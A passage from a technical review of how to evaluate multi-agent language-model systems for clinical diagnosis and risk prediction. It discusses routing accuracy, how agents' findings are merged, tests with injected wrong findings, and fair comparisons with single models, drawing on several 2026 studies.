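- a focal neurological deficit, such as weakness on one side
- a first or worst-ever headache in someone aged 40 or over

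The orchestrator reads a short free-text description of the patient (a vignette) and writes a routing record. In it, the orchestrator names the agents to call, gives a reason in at most 30 words and quotes the supporting passages. Those agents work in parallel, and each answers yes or no with an explanation. An ordinary software function then checks that every agent ran, and the system collects the answers.

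Wu and colleagues added that check because small language models sometimes named an agent and then failed to launch it. As they describe it, the function looks for agents that the orchestrator named. It can therefore repair a failed launch, but it would not run the meningismus agent if the orchestrator overlooked the stiff neck and never named that agent.

They tested two ways of prompting. The short version asks a bare question, such as whether the patient has papilledema. The guideline version adds a definition, a list of indicators and a rule for deciding. For comparison, a single model had to judge all seven flags in one step with each kind of prompt. The test used 90 published cases of secondary headache, which two headache specialists labelled by consensus, and five open models small enough for a clinic to run on its own computers. The same model played the orchestrator and all the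 specialists. The scores are F1, averaged over the cases:

| Model | Single model, short question | Single model, guideline | Agents, short question | Agents, guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |

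Wu and colleagues write that agents with guidelines did best for every model, but Llama scored 0.011 higher as a single model with the short question. One of the 90 cases could account for that gap. For the other four models, the agents with guidelines beat the best single-model score by 0.035 to 0.094.

Adding the guidelines without splitting the work among agents lowered every model's score, perhaps because the model had to apply seven sets of criteria at once. Splitting the work without the guidelines lowered the score for four of the five models.

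Even the best version missed about a fifth of a patient's red flags on average, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it isn't accurate enough for clinical use. Every patient in the test had a secondary headache, so the test didn't measure how often the system would raise a false alarm over an ordinary headache.

Wu and colleagues didn't test a version that ran all seven agents on every case, so their results don't show whether the orchestrator's selection of agents helped or hurt. In one of their examples, a patient with a fungal infection of the brain's lining was labeled with systemic illness and meningismus, but the Llama version reported only systemic illness. The meningismus agent may have answered no, or the orchestrator may never have called it, and the published output doesn't show which.

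Anyone with the system's saved routing records could probably calculate routing recall without further labelling. Each red flag has its own agent, so the specialists' labels also show which agents the orchestrator should have called. Precision would take more work, because calling an agent for an absent red flag isn't necessarily a mistake, just as a careful doctor might ask about papilledema to rule it out.

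### Settling disagreement in CAMP

The headache agents each answer a different question, so they rarely contradict one another. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes CAMP, a system in which all the specialists judge the same diagnoses, so it needs a rule for disputes. An "attending physician" agent, named after the senior doctor responsible for a patient in an American hospital, reads the case and marks each candidate diagnosis as accepted or rejected. It then recruits three specialists to suit the patient and tells each, in one sentence, what to look at. All the roles run on the same language model.

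Each specialist votes to keep or refuse every diagnosis, or stays neutral if the evidence is insufficient or the matter lies outside its field. With each vote it supplies a quotation from the notes, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short argument. The votes lead to one of three outcomes:

| Pattern of votes | Example with three specialists | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Strong consensus: no opposing votes, and fewer neutrals than votes cast | Two keep, one neutral | The specialists |
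| Weak consensus: no opposing votes, but at least as many neutrals as votes cast | One keep, two neutral | The attending agent's first judgement stands |
| Conflict: at least one keep and one refuse | Two refuse, one keep | The attending agent arbitrates, with instructions to weigh the arguments and not count votes |

CAMP's fallback for weak consensus can discard the only informed vote. Suppose a cardiologist, a kidney specialist and a lung specialist consider whether the breathless man has atrial fibrillation. The cardiologist votes to keep the diagnosis and quotes the ECG report, while the other two stay neutral because heart rhythms are outside their fields. CAMP then reverts to the attending agent's judgment from before it consulted anyone. An evaluator should score these fallback cases separately to see how often they discard the only informed vote.

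Lu and colleagues tested CAMP on 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. They masked the diagnoses and had the system pick the one to three correct ones from a list of 6 to 12. They left out patients with more than three final diagnoses, so the cases are simpler than many on a hospital ward. Compared with the same model working alone, CAMP raised F1 from 78.7 to 87.5 with Llama-3.1-70B, from 75.8 to 82.2 with GPT-OSS-20B and from 81.1 to 85.1 with Gemma-3-27B. With the much stronger GPT-5.4, the gain was only 1.4 points.

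It is unclear how much of this came from choosing the right specialists. With Llama, a majority vote among agents with identical prompts reached 85.8, most of the way to CAMP's score, using less than half the computation. The same vote did worse than a single agent with GPT-OSS and Gemma. With Gemma, two other multi-agent methods that don't choose specialists for each patient scored slightly higher than CAMP.

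Lu and colleagues checked the choice of specialists against the hospital service that had treated each patient, which the attending agent could not see. Psychiatrists made up 70% of the specialists recruited for psychiatry patients, and obstetrician-gynaecologists made up 50% for patients on that service. For neurology, neurosurgery and orthopaedics, the matching specialist made up between 35% and 41%. CAMP recruits three specialists for each patient, so these last figures are slightly above the 33% that one matching specialist on every panel would give.

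This is only a partial test of routing. The percentages are shares of all the specialists recruited, so they don't show how many patients had no matching specialist. A patient's service also doesn't reflect all the expertise they need. CAMP often gave podiatry patients an endocrinologist, which is sensible because diabetes causes many foot problems, but a strict comparison with the service would count it as an error.

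An auditor can use CAMP's voting records to check how the system settled a disagreement. In one case, the discharge diagnosis was an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) of the left middle cerebral artery. Two specialist agents voted to keep the diagnosis. The third refused because the notes mentioned only a "L-sided anterior aneurysm" and did not name the artery. The attending agent accepted the diagnosis, reasoning that the pattern of bleeding pointed to that artery. An auditor can look up each quotation in the notes, see that the dispute was about the artery's name, not whether the aneurysm existed, and ask a neurosurgeon whether the attending agent's inference was sound.

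The records can also show when arbitration departs from its instructions. In another case, the specialists disagreed over whether alcohol explained a man's unsteady walk, and the attending agent sided with the two who thought it did. Its main reason was that the man had been drinking shortly before his symptoms began. But it also cited the dissenter's lower confidence, which is a number that a language model assigned to its own opinion, and the agreement between the other two, which is a form of vote counting. An arbiter may also defer to whichever role sounds most senior.

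Lu and colleagues support the arbitration step only with examples, such as a case of mastitis (an inflamed breast) in which the attending agent correctly overruled two specialists. Examples can't show how often the agent overrules a majority that was right. An evaluator can find out by comparing the agent's decisions with a simple majority vote on every contested diagnosis. Suppose there are 100 such diagnoses, the majority is right on 70, and the agent overrules it 20 times. If 12 of those reversals correct a wrong diagnosis and 8 replace a right one, the agent is right on 74. That is four more than the majority, but the agent has also introduced eight new errors, which a clinician might find hard to spot because each comes with a plausible argument.

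### Going back for missing evidence

CAMP works from a fixed set of notes. *Clinical Agents* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes ClinicalAgents, a system whose orchestrator can also decide that it needs more information and return to an earlier stage. At each step, the orchestrator can call an agent, look up guidelines and similar past cases, go back, or stop.

It chooses by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The language model first rates the possible actions and keeps the most promising. For each of these the system simulates several ways the case could continue, and averages the rewards. It then picks the action with the best combination of average reward and initial rating. The reward at each step is:

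reward = α × (fall in the number of missing items) + β × (rise in confidence) − γ (only if neither improved)

Here α, β and γ are fixed weights, and a change for the worse counts as zero in the first two terms. After forming a hypothesis, the orchestrator lists any critical evidence that is missing. If it lists any, it goes back to the relevant stage, such as image reading for a missing scan.

The weakness of this reward is that the language model generates both the list of missing evidence and the confidence rating. The reward goes up if the model leaves a relevant echocardiogram off the list or raises its confidence in a wrong diagnosis. Clinicians could test this by writing their own list of missing evidence for a sample of cases at the same point in the run.

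Ge and colleagues evaluated the system on 2,023 cases from MedChain, a benchmark that takes a patient through referral, test ordering, examination, diagnosis and treatment. They also ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. All versions used GPT-5.2, and all scores run from 0 to 1:

| Version | Test ordering | Diagnosis | Average of all measures |
|---|---|---|---|
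| Fixed sequence of stages | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.452 |
| With both memories | 0.416 | 0.581 | 0.476 |
| With search and working memory | 0.465 | 0.591 | 0.496 |
| Full system | 0.482 | 0.598 | 0.511 |

The working memory tracks the current patient, and the other memory holds the guidelines and past cases. The test-ordering score is the number of tests on both the system's list and the reference list, divided by the number on either. Another language model graded the diagnoses, and its grades agreed well with those of two clinicians (kappas of 0.77 and 0.82).

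The fairest measure of the orchestrator is the difference between the full system and the version that has both memories but no search or backtracking. Search and backtracking together added 0.066 to the score for test ordering but less than 0.02 to the score for diagnosis, so an evaluation of diagnosis alone would have missed most of the improvement. No version used search without backtracking, so the ablation can't separate their effects.

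Ge and colleagues also report that when the first hypothesis was wrong, the orchestrator went back in 83% of cases and reached the correct diagnosis in 64%. The 83% is a kind of sensitivity and should be reported with a matching specificity, because an orchestrator that always went back would score 100%. They don't report how often the orchestrator went back when the first hypothesis was right, or how often it then abandoned a correct diagnosis.

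Going back for missing evidence helps only if that evidence exists. In one of their examples, a patient with a cough, fever and weight loss seemed to have bacterial pneumonia until an X-ray showed a suspicious mass, and the orchestrator went on to find lung cancer and tuberculosis as well. In another, involving a patient with advanced cervical cancer, the orchestrator went back twice and ordered the right scans, but the record didn't contain them. It left viral hepatitis and hydronephrosis (a swollen kidney) unresolved, although the opening description listed a history of hepatitis B infection and hydronephrosis. Evaluators who scored the final diagnosis would count this as a failure, but if they scored the decision to stop, they could give credit for recognising that evidence was missing.

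ClinicalAgents showed no statistically significant improvement on four sets of standalone medical questions. Ge and colleagues explain that such questions rarely trigger backtracking. Scores on them therefore can't validate an orchestrator's ability to backtrack.

### Separating evidence from diagnosis in Aegle and MAP

*Beyond the Individual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Aegle, a system designed for a patient's first outpatient visit. ClinicalAgents depends on going back to gather more evidence, which Aegle forbids. Aegle's agents first question the patient and fill in a structured record of symptoms, history and test results. The system then freezes that record before the specialists propose diagnoses. An auditor can therefore see exactly what evidence the diagnosis rested on, and knows that no agent adjusted the history to fit it. However, a specialist who thinks of a decisive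 question at the diagnosis stage can no longer ask it.

On 1,500 Chinese hospital cases, Aegle diagnosed 46.9% correctly, compared with 25.6% for the same model alone and 39.6% when that model reasoned step by step. Its orchestrator handles simple questions itself and calls specialists only when it classifies a case as complex. It called an average of 2.4 specialists per case, compared with 3.7 and 5.0 in two older systems. When Chen, Li and colleagues removed this selective calling, the score for clinical reasoning in the notes fell by about 4 points out of 100, compared with 22 points when they removed the structured record. Selective calling apparently saves computation without harming the notes, but the researchers did not check whether the orchestrator chose the right specialists.

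MAP, a system for hospital inpatients, has triage, diagnosis and treatment agents, and a chief agent that supervises them. The chief agent criticises the others' reasoning only during training and takes no part once the system is in use (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *MAP*). A hospital running MAP would therefore have a fixed chain of three agents, with no orchestrator to supervise them or catch a mistake.

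The triage agent routes each patient to one of nine units, where that unit's diagnosis agent takes over. Chen, Peng and colleagues scored this step separately by comparing the agent's choice with the unit that first admitted the patient in MIMIC-IV. Llama 3 8B, the model underlying MAP, chose that unit for 60.3% of patients before any additional training. The standard is imperfect because several units overlap and a hospital may place a patient wherever it has a free bed.

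### Who scored the routing

Of the systems above, only the health-checkup orchestrator has a full score for the agents it called. For the others, most of the evidence is indirect.

| System | What the researchers checked about the orchestrator's choices |
|---|---|
| Health-checkup system | The set of agents called, against labels |
| CAMP | The specialists recruited, against the patient's hospital service; arbitration through examples only |
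| ClinicalAgents | The department and tests chosen, against the benchmark's answers, and backtracking after a wrong hypothesis; not the agents called |
| MAP | The patient's first unit, against the hospital record |
| Aegle | The number of specialists, but not which ones |
| Headache system | Nothing directly; only the final red flags |

Other studies also infer routing quality from the final result. *Sparse Multi-Stage Expert-Agent Routing for Complex Clinical Reasoning* (2026) presents as evidence for its router that diagnoses stay as good with fewer calls to expert agents, including on 200 real cases from hospital team meetings. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, an experiment from Mount Sinai in New York, likewise scores the completed tasks. If accuracy holds steady with fewer calls, most of the dropped calls were probably unnecessary. But an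 average over hundreds of cases can hide the few patients for whom the orchestrator left out a necessary agent.

Developers can score routing without labelling every case by hand. Microsoft's evaluation tools for its healthcare orchestrator use a language model to judge, as a separate measure, whether the orchestrator selected the right agents and tools. That judge may miss the same things the orchestrator misses, especially if both run on the same model. Clinicians should therefore label a random sample of cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. When they find calls the orchestrator failed to make, the evaluator should check how many of them the judge also found.

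## Testing modality-specific agents and the merging of their findings

Once the orchestrator has called the right agents, their findings can still be wrong, and the synthesis can still mishandle correct ones. An evaluator can tell these failures apart by running four tests in order on the same patients:

1. Score each agent alone, on its own kind of data and against its own reference standard.
2. Score the merged output, and compare it with the best single agent and with a plain average of the agents' scores.
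3. Remove one modality at a time and measure how far the merged score falls.
4. Replace one agent's finding with a wrong one, leave everything else alone, and see whether the synthesis catches it.

Testing systems on the same patients matters because the differences between them are often small. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) includes a task with 250 patients, 34 of whom had the outcome. With so few, the standard deviation of an AUROC is about 0.047, and a gap smaller than about 0.09 can't be established from two systems' separate scores. Comparing both systems' predictions for each patient is more precise.

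The same study shows that a merging step can break without anyone noticing. In an early run, the verification stage of its system, Cedar, wasn't working, so the "merged" probability was just Cedar's first estimate. In a rival configuration, the software could not parse the output for any patient, which gave an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Truncated output caused both failures. The researchers found them by running preplanned mechanical checks on a pilot group. Without these checks, the results would have looked like a large win for Cedar. Evaluators can similarly confirm that every output parses and that the merged score sometimes differs from each agent's own.

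### How HetMedAgent weights its findings

Wang and colleagues give formulas for merging findings in HetMedAgent, their system with separate ECG and echocardiogram agents. Each specialist agent returns a written finding and a confidence score. The system calculates a conflict score for how much the finding differs from the other agents' findings, and combines the two scores into a weight. It writes each weight beside its finding in the prompt of a general language model (GPT-4o in the main tests), which makes the prediction.

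The confidence comes from the probability that the agent gave each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote the finding. It is the geometric mean of those probabilities. Suppose the breathless man's ECG agent gives "atrial" a probability of 0.69 and then gives "fibrillation" 0.95:

c = √(0.69 × 0.95) ≈ 0.81

"Fibrillation" is the most likely word to follow "atrial" in an ECG report, so it raises the confidence c without adding evidence about this patient's heart. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that c measures certainty about the wording, not clinical correctness.

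For the conflict score, another model turns each finding into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity s between two embeddings runs from −1 to 1. Each agent's conflict score is:

δ = 1 − the average of (1 + s)/2 over the other agents

The weights are then:

w = softmax(log c + log(1 − δ))

Softmax turns a set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Because of the logarithms in this formula, each agent's weight is its c × (1 − δ) divided by the total for all agents.

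Suppose two of the breathless man's agents are wrong. The notes agent attributes his breathlessness to his lungs and the ECG agent finds no sign of heart disease, while the echocardiogram agent correctly reports heart failure. The two wrong findings have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to the echocardiogram finding. The notes agent's conflict score is 1 − (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.25, and the echocardiogram agent's is 1 − (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.40.

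| Agent | Confidence, c | Conflict, δ | c × (1 − δ) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.37 |
| ECG | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.600 | 0.33 |
| Echocardiogram | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.540 | 0.30 |

The echocardiogram agent gets the lowest weight even though it is right and the only agent with a direct measurement of how well the heart pumps. If the weights depended only on confidence, it would have tied for the highest. Even a confidence of 1 would raise its weight only to 0.32, below the notes agent's 0.36.

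The formula counts agreement as a sign of reliability, which makes sense when agents answer the same question from independent data. But if an ECG agent reports atrial fibrillation and an echocardiogram agent reports weak pumping, the difference in meaning produces a conflict score even though the findings don't contradict each other. Wang and colleagues treat a lower average score as an improvement (0.279 for their agents, against 0.305 and 0.323 for two older designs). A lower score could also mean that the two agents gave less distinct information.

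Wang and colleagues' experiments did not test how the conflict score affects the weights. With only two specialists, both conflict scores depend on the same similarity, so they are equal and cancel out, leaving the first specialist with a weight of c₁/(c₁ + c₂). All the heart experiments used two specialists, an additional chest X-ray experiment used one, and the paper leaves larger groups to future work. In the heart experiments, the conflict score affected only which cases to pass to a clinician.

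### HetMedAgent's results on heart patients

The heart tests used 613 cases from 514 patients, each with an ECG image and a written echocardiogram report. There were three yes-or-no predictions:

- whether the patient would be admitted for cardiovascular disease within 180 days (305 of the 613 were)
- whether the cause of that admission would be heart failure or something else (113 of the 305 had heart failure)
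- whether a future cardiovascular admission would last six days or more, which served as the measure of severity

The table gives AUROCs for the full system, two altered versions and some of the systems Wang and colleagues compared it with. MedAgents was the best of the other multi-agent systems, and Meditron, a language model trained on medical text, was the best single model.

| System | Admission | Cause | Long stay |
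|---|---|---|---|
| HetMedAgent | 0.866 | 0.801 | 0.727 |
| HetMedAgent, no weights in the prompt | 0.847 | 0.779 | 0.704 |
| HetMedAgent, the two agents' weights swapped | 0.783 | 0.766 | 0.725 |
| MedAgents | 0.823 | 0.751 | 0.692 |
| AgentClinic | 0.817 | 0.738 | 0.681 |
| Meditron | 0.801 | 0.723 | 0.673 |

Without the weights, HetMedAgent keeps about half of its average lead over MedAgents. Swapping the weights lowers the AUROC for admission by 0.083, to below that of MedAgents, so the reasoning model was using the numbers. The results for long stays are harder to explain, because swapped weights did better than no weights and almost as well as the correct ones. This suggests that having numbers in the prompt mattered more than their values. No formula controls how GPT-4o responds to a weight in its prompt, so an evaluator has to test the effect of the weights separately for each task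 and model.

The modality tests give better evidence for the specialists. GPT-4o alone had an average AUROC of 0.671 across the three tasks. This rose to 0.734 with the ECG agent, 0.752 with the echocardiogram agent, and 0.798 with both, so each agent improved on what the other achieved alone. With only one specialist, the system was no better than MedAgents, which averaged 0.755. The choice of general model mattered less. Replacing GPT-4o with the weakest of five alternatives lowered the average AUROC by 0.034, whereas removing the ECG agent lowered it by 0.046. An evaluator who repeats this test should give the general model the raw report and tracing in every version. Otherwise, the gain could come from the extra data rather than the specialist's skill in reading them.

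The scores for the individual agents are less informative. Wang and colleagues compared each agent's text with an expert's using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning word by word, and got 0.800 for the echocardiogram agent and 0.717 for the ECG agent. "Atrial fibrillation" and "no atrial fibrillation" are opposite findings but share most of their words, so a high BERTScore doesn't guarantee a correct reading. Sensitivity and specificity for each named finding would show how often the ECG agent is wrong about atrial fibrillation. The echocardiogram agent also starts from a written report, so its score doesn't reflect errors in the original measurements.

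In the chest X-ray experiment, HetMedAgent had to identify the 67 of 668 patients who needed urgent care. It found 51 of them, with 72 false alarms. A conventional model trained on the same images and text found 48, only three fewer, with 90 false alarms.

### Cerebra's dementia predictions at four sites

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multidisciplinary AI Board for Multimodal Dementia Characterization and Risk Assessment*, ran more of the four tests on Cerebra. Cerebra has one agent for structured records such as diagnoses and medications, one for clinical notes and one for images. Each agent trains its own machine-learning models and returns a probability with supporting evidence. A summary agent then leads a discussion in which the agents propose and criticise conclusions, after which it produces a final risk estimate.

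The data came from two NYU Langone hospital sites in New York, the University of Florida's health system and a network of providers in Indiana. Together they cover about 3 million patients, of whom more than 100,000 met the study's criteria. The New York sites had brain scans, Florida had retinal scans, and Indiana had no images. Liu and colleagues trained and tested Cerebra separately at each site. The results therefore show that hospitals with different data can retrain the design, but not that a version trained in New York would work in Florida.

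The main task was to predict a first dementia diagnosis in people with no recorded cognitive impairment. At the main NYU hospital, Cerebra's results compare with those of the best single-modality agent as follows:

| Prediction period | AUROC, Cerebra | AUROC, best single agent | AUPRC, Cerebra | AUPRC, best single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| 2 years | 0.755 | 0.719 | 0.156 | 0.122 |
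| 3 years | 0.801 | 0.735 | 0.201 | 0.174 |

Merging improved the AUROC for every period, but at one year it lowered the AUPRC, which depends more on the patients ranked highest. A memory clinic with few appointments might therefore do better with the best single agent for one-year predictions, although the AUPRC gap of 0.008 is small and may be due to chance.

Cerebra showed a similar pattern in identifying existing dementia. Its AUROC was higher than any single agent's at all four sites, by 1.1 to 4.1 points on a 100-point scale, but its AUPRC was higher only in Indiana and Florida.

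The AUPRCs look low because dementia was rare in these groups. Random ranking gives an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, which was between 2.9% and 8.5% at the three other sites. Cerebra's AUPRCs there were roughly 2.6 to 6 times that baseline, and its AUROCs ranged from 0.700 to 0.794. Any errors in the diagnosis codes used as labels would also affect these figures.

Liu and colleagues compared Cerebra's propose-and-criticise discussion with four other ways of merging the three agents' findings. Three used the lowest, highest or average of the agents' risk scores, and the fourth was a discussion in which the agents spoke in a fixed order. Cerebra's discussion predicted three-year risk better than all four. The agents' scores were only moderately correlated, so there was separate information to combine.

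They also withheld one or more kinds of data when making predictions. Performance stayed competitive when they used only one modality and rose as they added others. But withholding data differs somewhat from missing data in a clinic, where doctors tend to order a brain scan because something worries them. Patients without a scan may therefore differ from patients whose scan a researcher has hidden. An evaluator should report results separately for people who never had the scan.

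Cerebra can also store corrections in a notebook that guides later predictions. Liu and colleagues simulated clinicians' feedback by having a language model write lessons from wrong predictions. Six lessons raised the AUROC from 0.746 to 0.760, and adding more raised it to at most 0.763. Such a test must draw its lessons from cases that are not used for scoring.

### Six clinicians with and without Cerebra

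Liu and colleagues then asked six clinicians to judge whether patients would receive a dementia diagnosis within three years. Each clinician reviewed 40 cases, half high-risk and half low-risk, in a randomised cross-over design. They read 20 cases with Cerebra's dashboard and 20 without it, for a total of 120 readings per condition.

| Measure | Without Cerebra | With Cerebra | Change in percentage points |
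|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.8% | 83.3% | +17.5 |
| Sensitivity | 58.0% | 87.8% | +29.8 |
| Specificity | 73.5% | 78.7% | +5.2 |

The clinicians' confidence also rose. They judged that the dashboard improved their understanding of the patient's risk in 69.8% of their ratings and made the decision easier in 71.9%. These percentages match 67 and 69 out of 96 ratings but are impossible with 120, so about a fifth of the assisted readings apparently went unrated.

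The gain in accuracy is large, but it comes from six clinicians and from cases where high risk was far more common than in practice. In a population where 5% of people are later diagnosed with dementia, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that about 10% of those flagged by unaided clinicians, and 18% of those flagged by clinicians using Cerebra, would be diagnosed. Cerebra's own accuracy on the same cases would also be a useful comparison, because clinicians could improve just by copying accurate predictions.

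### Merging failures in intensive care

Cerebra's agents train models for their own data. Systems built only from language models have done worse at predicting deaths in intensive care. *When Teamwork Fails*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, stress-tested established ways of making agents collaborate on this task and identified three structural failures that compound one another. As the systems became more complex, they also became disproportionately sensitive to changes in their inputs.

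Al Jorf and Shamout (2026), in *AgentRx*, give figures for individual schemes on the same kind of task. They used data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital, and tested on 4,925 patients from MIMIC-IV. The data were a summary of the patient's history, measurements such as heart rate, radiology reports and, for about a quarter of the patients, a chest X-ray image. The AUROCs below are for Qwen2.5-VL, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical one:

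| Scheme | How it reaches a prediction | Qwen | Huatuo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Reads all the data together | 0.756 | 0.762 |
| Traj-CoA | Several agents digest the measurements, and a judge reads the result with the other data | 0.762 | 0.744 |
| Majority vote | One agent per kind of data, with their probabilities averaged | 0.748 | 0.711 |
| MedAgents | Agents in fixed roles write a joint summary | 0.662 | 0.606 |
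| Debate | One agent per kind of data, discussing until they agree | 0.631 | 0.628 |
| MDAgents | A group chosen to suit the severity of the case | 0.624 | 0.490 |
| Meta-prompting | A lead agent decides or creates experts to help | 0.599 | 0.636 |

MedPatch, a conventional model trained to combine these kinds of data, reached 0.877. All the language models in the table have seven or eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which might collaborate better.

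With Qwen, debate failed when the agents exchanged their views. Working alone, the radiology-report agent scored 0.684, the summary agent 0.666, the measurements agent 0.662 and the X-ray agent 0.538. Averaging their probabilities gave 0.748, so their combined predictions contained useful information. After debate, the system scored 0.631, lower than three of the four agents alone. When Al Jorf and Shamout let every agent in the debate see all the data, Qwen's score rose to 0.707, still below the 0.756 of a single agent with all the data. Splitting up the data therefore explains only part of the loss.

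The saved debates suggest why. Qwen's agents agreed in the first round on all 4,925 patients, so they never really debated. With MedGemma, a smaller medical model, the agents disagreed at first on 76 patients, then settled on the first-round majority's answer for 75 of them. A lone agent with the right answer would have been overruled each of those times, which is harsher than HetMedAgent's weighting. With LLaVA-Med, the agents never agreed on about half the patients, and the score was 0.495, no better than chance.

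Traj-CoA is the exception, probably because its judge receives the other kinds of data directly, not only other agents' conclusions about them. It is close to a single agent, with other agents preparing some of its input.

Al Jorf and Shamout also conclude that single agents are better calibrated, meaning that their predicted risks are closer to the actual rates. If a system gives 100 patients a 20% risk of death and 30 of them die, its error for that group is 10 points. The conclusion holds for Qwen's predictions of death, where the average error was 2.3 points for the single agent and 11.1 points for majority voting. It does not hold for Qwen's predictions of a stay longer than seven days, where the average error was 41.1 points for the single agent and 4.6 points for majority voting.

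Their modality test shows two ways an ablation can mislead. Adding the X-ray images to the patient summary raised a single Qwen agent's AUROC by only 0.004, and then adding the radiology reports raised it by another 0.061. Most patients had no X-ray image, so the average understates how much the images help for those who did. The reports also describe many of the same scans. When two sources overlap, removing either one may hardly change the score even though the system relies on the information they share. Evaluators should therefore also remove overlapping sources together, and report results among patients who have the data being tested.

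Extra information can also worsen a model's predictions. In *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026), a large model that predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV with step-by-step reasoning had an F1 of 58.3. Adding retrieved medical knowledge lowered the score to 37.7, and adding examples of similar patients as well raised it to 52.8. Multi-agent versions with the same additions scored higher than 52.8, and the paper attributes the gain to the multi-agent layout. But the fairest comparison for a multi-agent system is the best single-agent version, which here is the model without additions.

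### Feeding in a wrong finding

The remaining test changes one finding and leaves the rest of the case unchanged. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), a general benchmark of how errors spread between agents, uses a procedure that suits clinical systems well. To create a factual error, it changes one concrete item, such as a date or a quantity, with the smallest edit that still reads naturally. It also includes a run that changes only the style, a run in which one agent returns a notice that its output is unavailable, and a final run with the original agent restored. A separate judge grades the final answers, and the agents never see the correct answer.

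The style-only version matters because language models sometimes change their answers when the wording changes. Suppose an evaluator takes 100 patients with a normal heart rhythm, none of whom the system would give a blood thinner. The evaluator changes the ECG agent's finding from "normal rhythm" to "atrial fibrillation" and reruns the synthesis:

| Response of the synthesis | False finding | Reworded true finding |
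|---|---|---|
| Recommends a blood thinner | 60 | 5 |
| Points out a conflict or asks for another ECG | 25 | 5 |
| Leaves the recommendation as it was, without comment | 15 | 90 |

The false finding led to a blood thinner in 60 cases, but rewording alone did so in five, so the finding itself accounts for about 55. The 15 cases in the bottom row are ambiguous because the synthesis may have rejected the false finding, or it may have ignored the ECG agent, in which case it would miss correct findings too. To find out which, the evaluator should repeat the test with patients who do have atrial fibrillation and see whether a correct report changes the recommendation.

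The synthesis can catch an error only if something else in the case contradicts it. If the ECG agent wrongly reports atrial fibrillation, a nurse's note of a regular pulse would cast doubt on the finding, but many records have no such note. Clinicians should mark before the test which false findings the other evidence contradicts, and the evaluator should report what share of those the synthesis catches. Only a more accurate ECG agent or a second reading of the tracing can protect against the rest.

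The injected errors should resemble those the agent made when it was scored alone. For example, if the ECG agent often mistook premature beats for atrial fibrillation, the evaluator should inject that error. The test is worth repeating with high and low confidence attached to the error, since swapping HetMedAgent's weights alone worsened its predictions.

Errors can also arise between agents. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) defines 15 types of fault, some within an agent and some in the coordination between agents. It introduces them by changing prompts, rewriting responses or altering the routing of messages. In a hospital, a routing fault could attach one patient's ECG finding to another patient's case. An evaluator could test for that by swapping two patients' findings and checking whether the synthesis flags the mismatch in age or date.

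Simulated medical consultations provide some evidence of how much a wrong contribution matters. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) inserted right or wrong guidance at vulnerable points in 25 scenarios. When the guidance came only while the specialist agents were working, accuracy was 60% with the most direct correct guidance and between 40% and 48% with wrong guidance, a difference of only three to five scenarios. Repeated wrong guidance lowered accuracy further. A test with a single false finding may therefore underestimate the harm from an agent that makes the same mistake every time the orchestrator calls it.

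## Comparing many agents with one

A multi-agent system can pass all four tests and still be no better than a single model that reads the whole record. Extra agents add delay, expense and more places where a finding can be lost, so an evaluator needs to know what benefit they bring. Many published comparisons can't show this because the systems compared differ in more than the number of agents.

### Five conditions for a fair comparison

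The single agent and the team should have the same underlying model, the same inputs and tools, and a similar computing budget. The evaluator should also run both several times, and write the single agent's prompt as carefully as the team's. Breaking any of these conditions can produce a gain that has nothing to do with teamwork:

- The team has a stronger model. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, gave hard cases to a simulated panel of doctors built on OpenAI's o3. The panel solved 81.9%, and the older GPT-4o working alone solved 49.3%. But o3 alone solved 78.6%, so 29 of those 33 points came from the better model.
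- The team sees more evidence. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, a team of three o3-mini agents diagnosed 77.0% of patients correctly and a single o3-mini 63.5%. Both could request tests. The team asked for about three laboratory tests and 1.6 scans per patient, while the single agent asked for almost none.
- The team does more computing. Several answers and a vote can improve accuracy even when every answer comes from the same prompt. With Llama, such a vote took a single model most of the way to CAMP's score.
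- The team gets its luckiest run. Suppose a system averages 70% and its runs typically vary by 3 points either way (one standard deviation). The best of five runs will average about 73.5%. Comparing that with one run of an equally good single agent gives a false gain of 3.5 points.
- The single agent gets a poor prompt. In the headache study by Wu and colleagues, a single model did better with the short question than with the guidelines. Using the better prompt as the baseline cuts the Qwen-8b agents' lead in F1 from 0.074 to 0.037 and turns the Llama agents' small lead into a small deficit.

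Computing is the easiest condition to equalize. The evaluator can have the single model answer repeatedly until it has used about as many tokens as the team, then take a majority vote. To equalize the evidence, the evaluator can give the single agent every test result that the team obtained. If the single agent then does as well as the team, the team's advantage was in choosing which tests to order, and a better prompt might help the single agent do the same.

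### Eighty tasks at Mount Sinai

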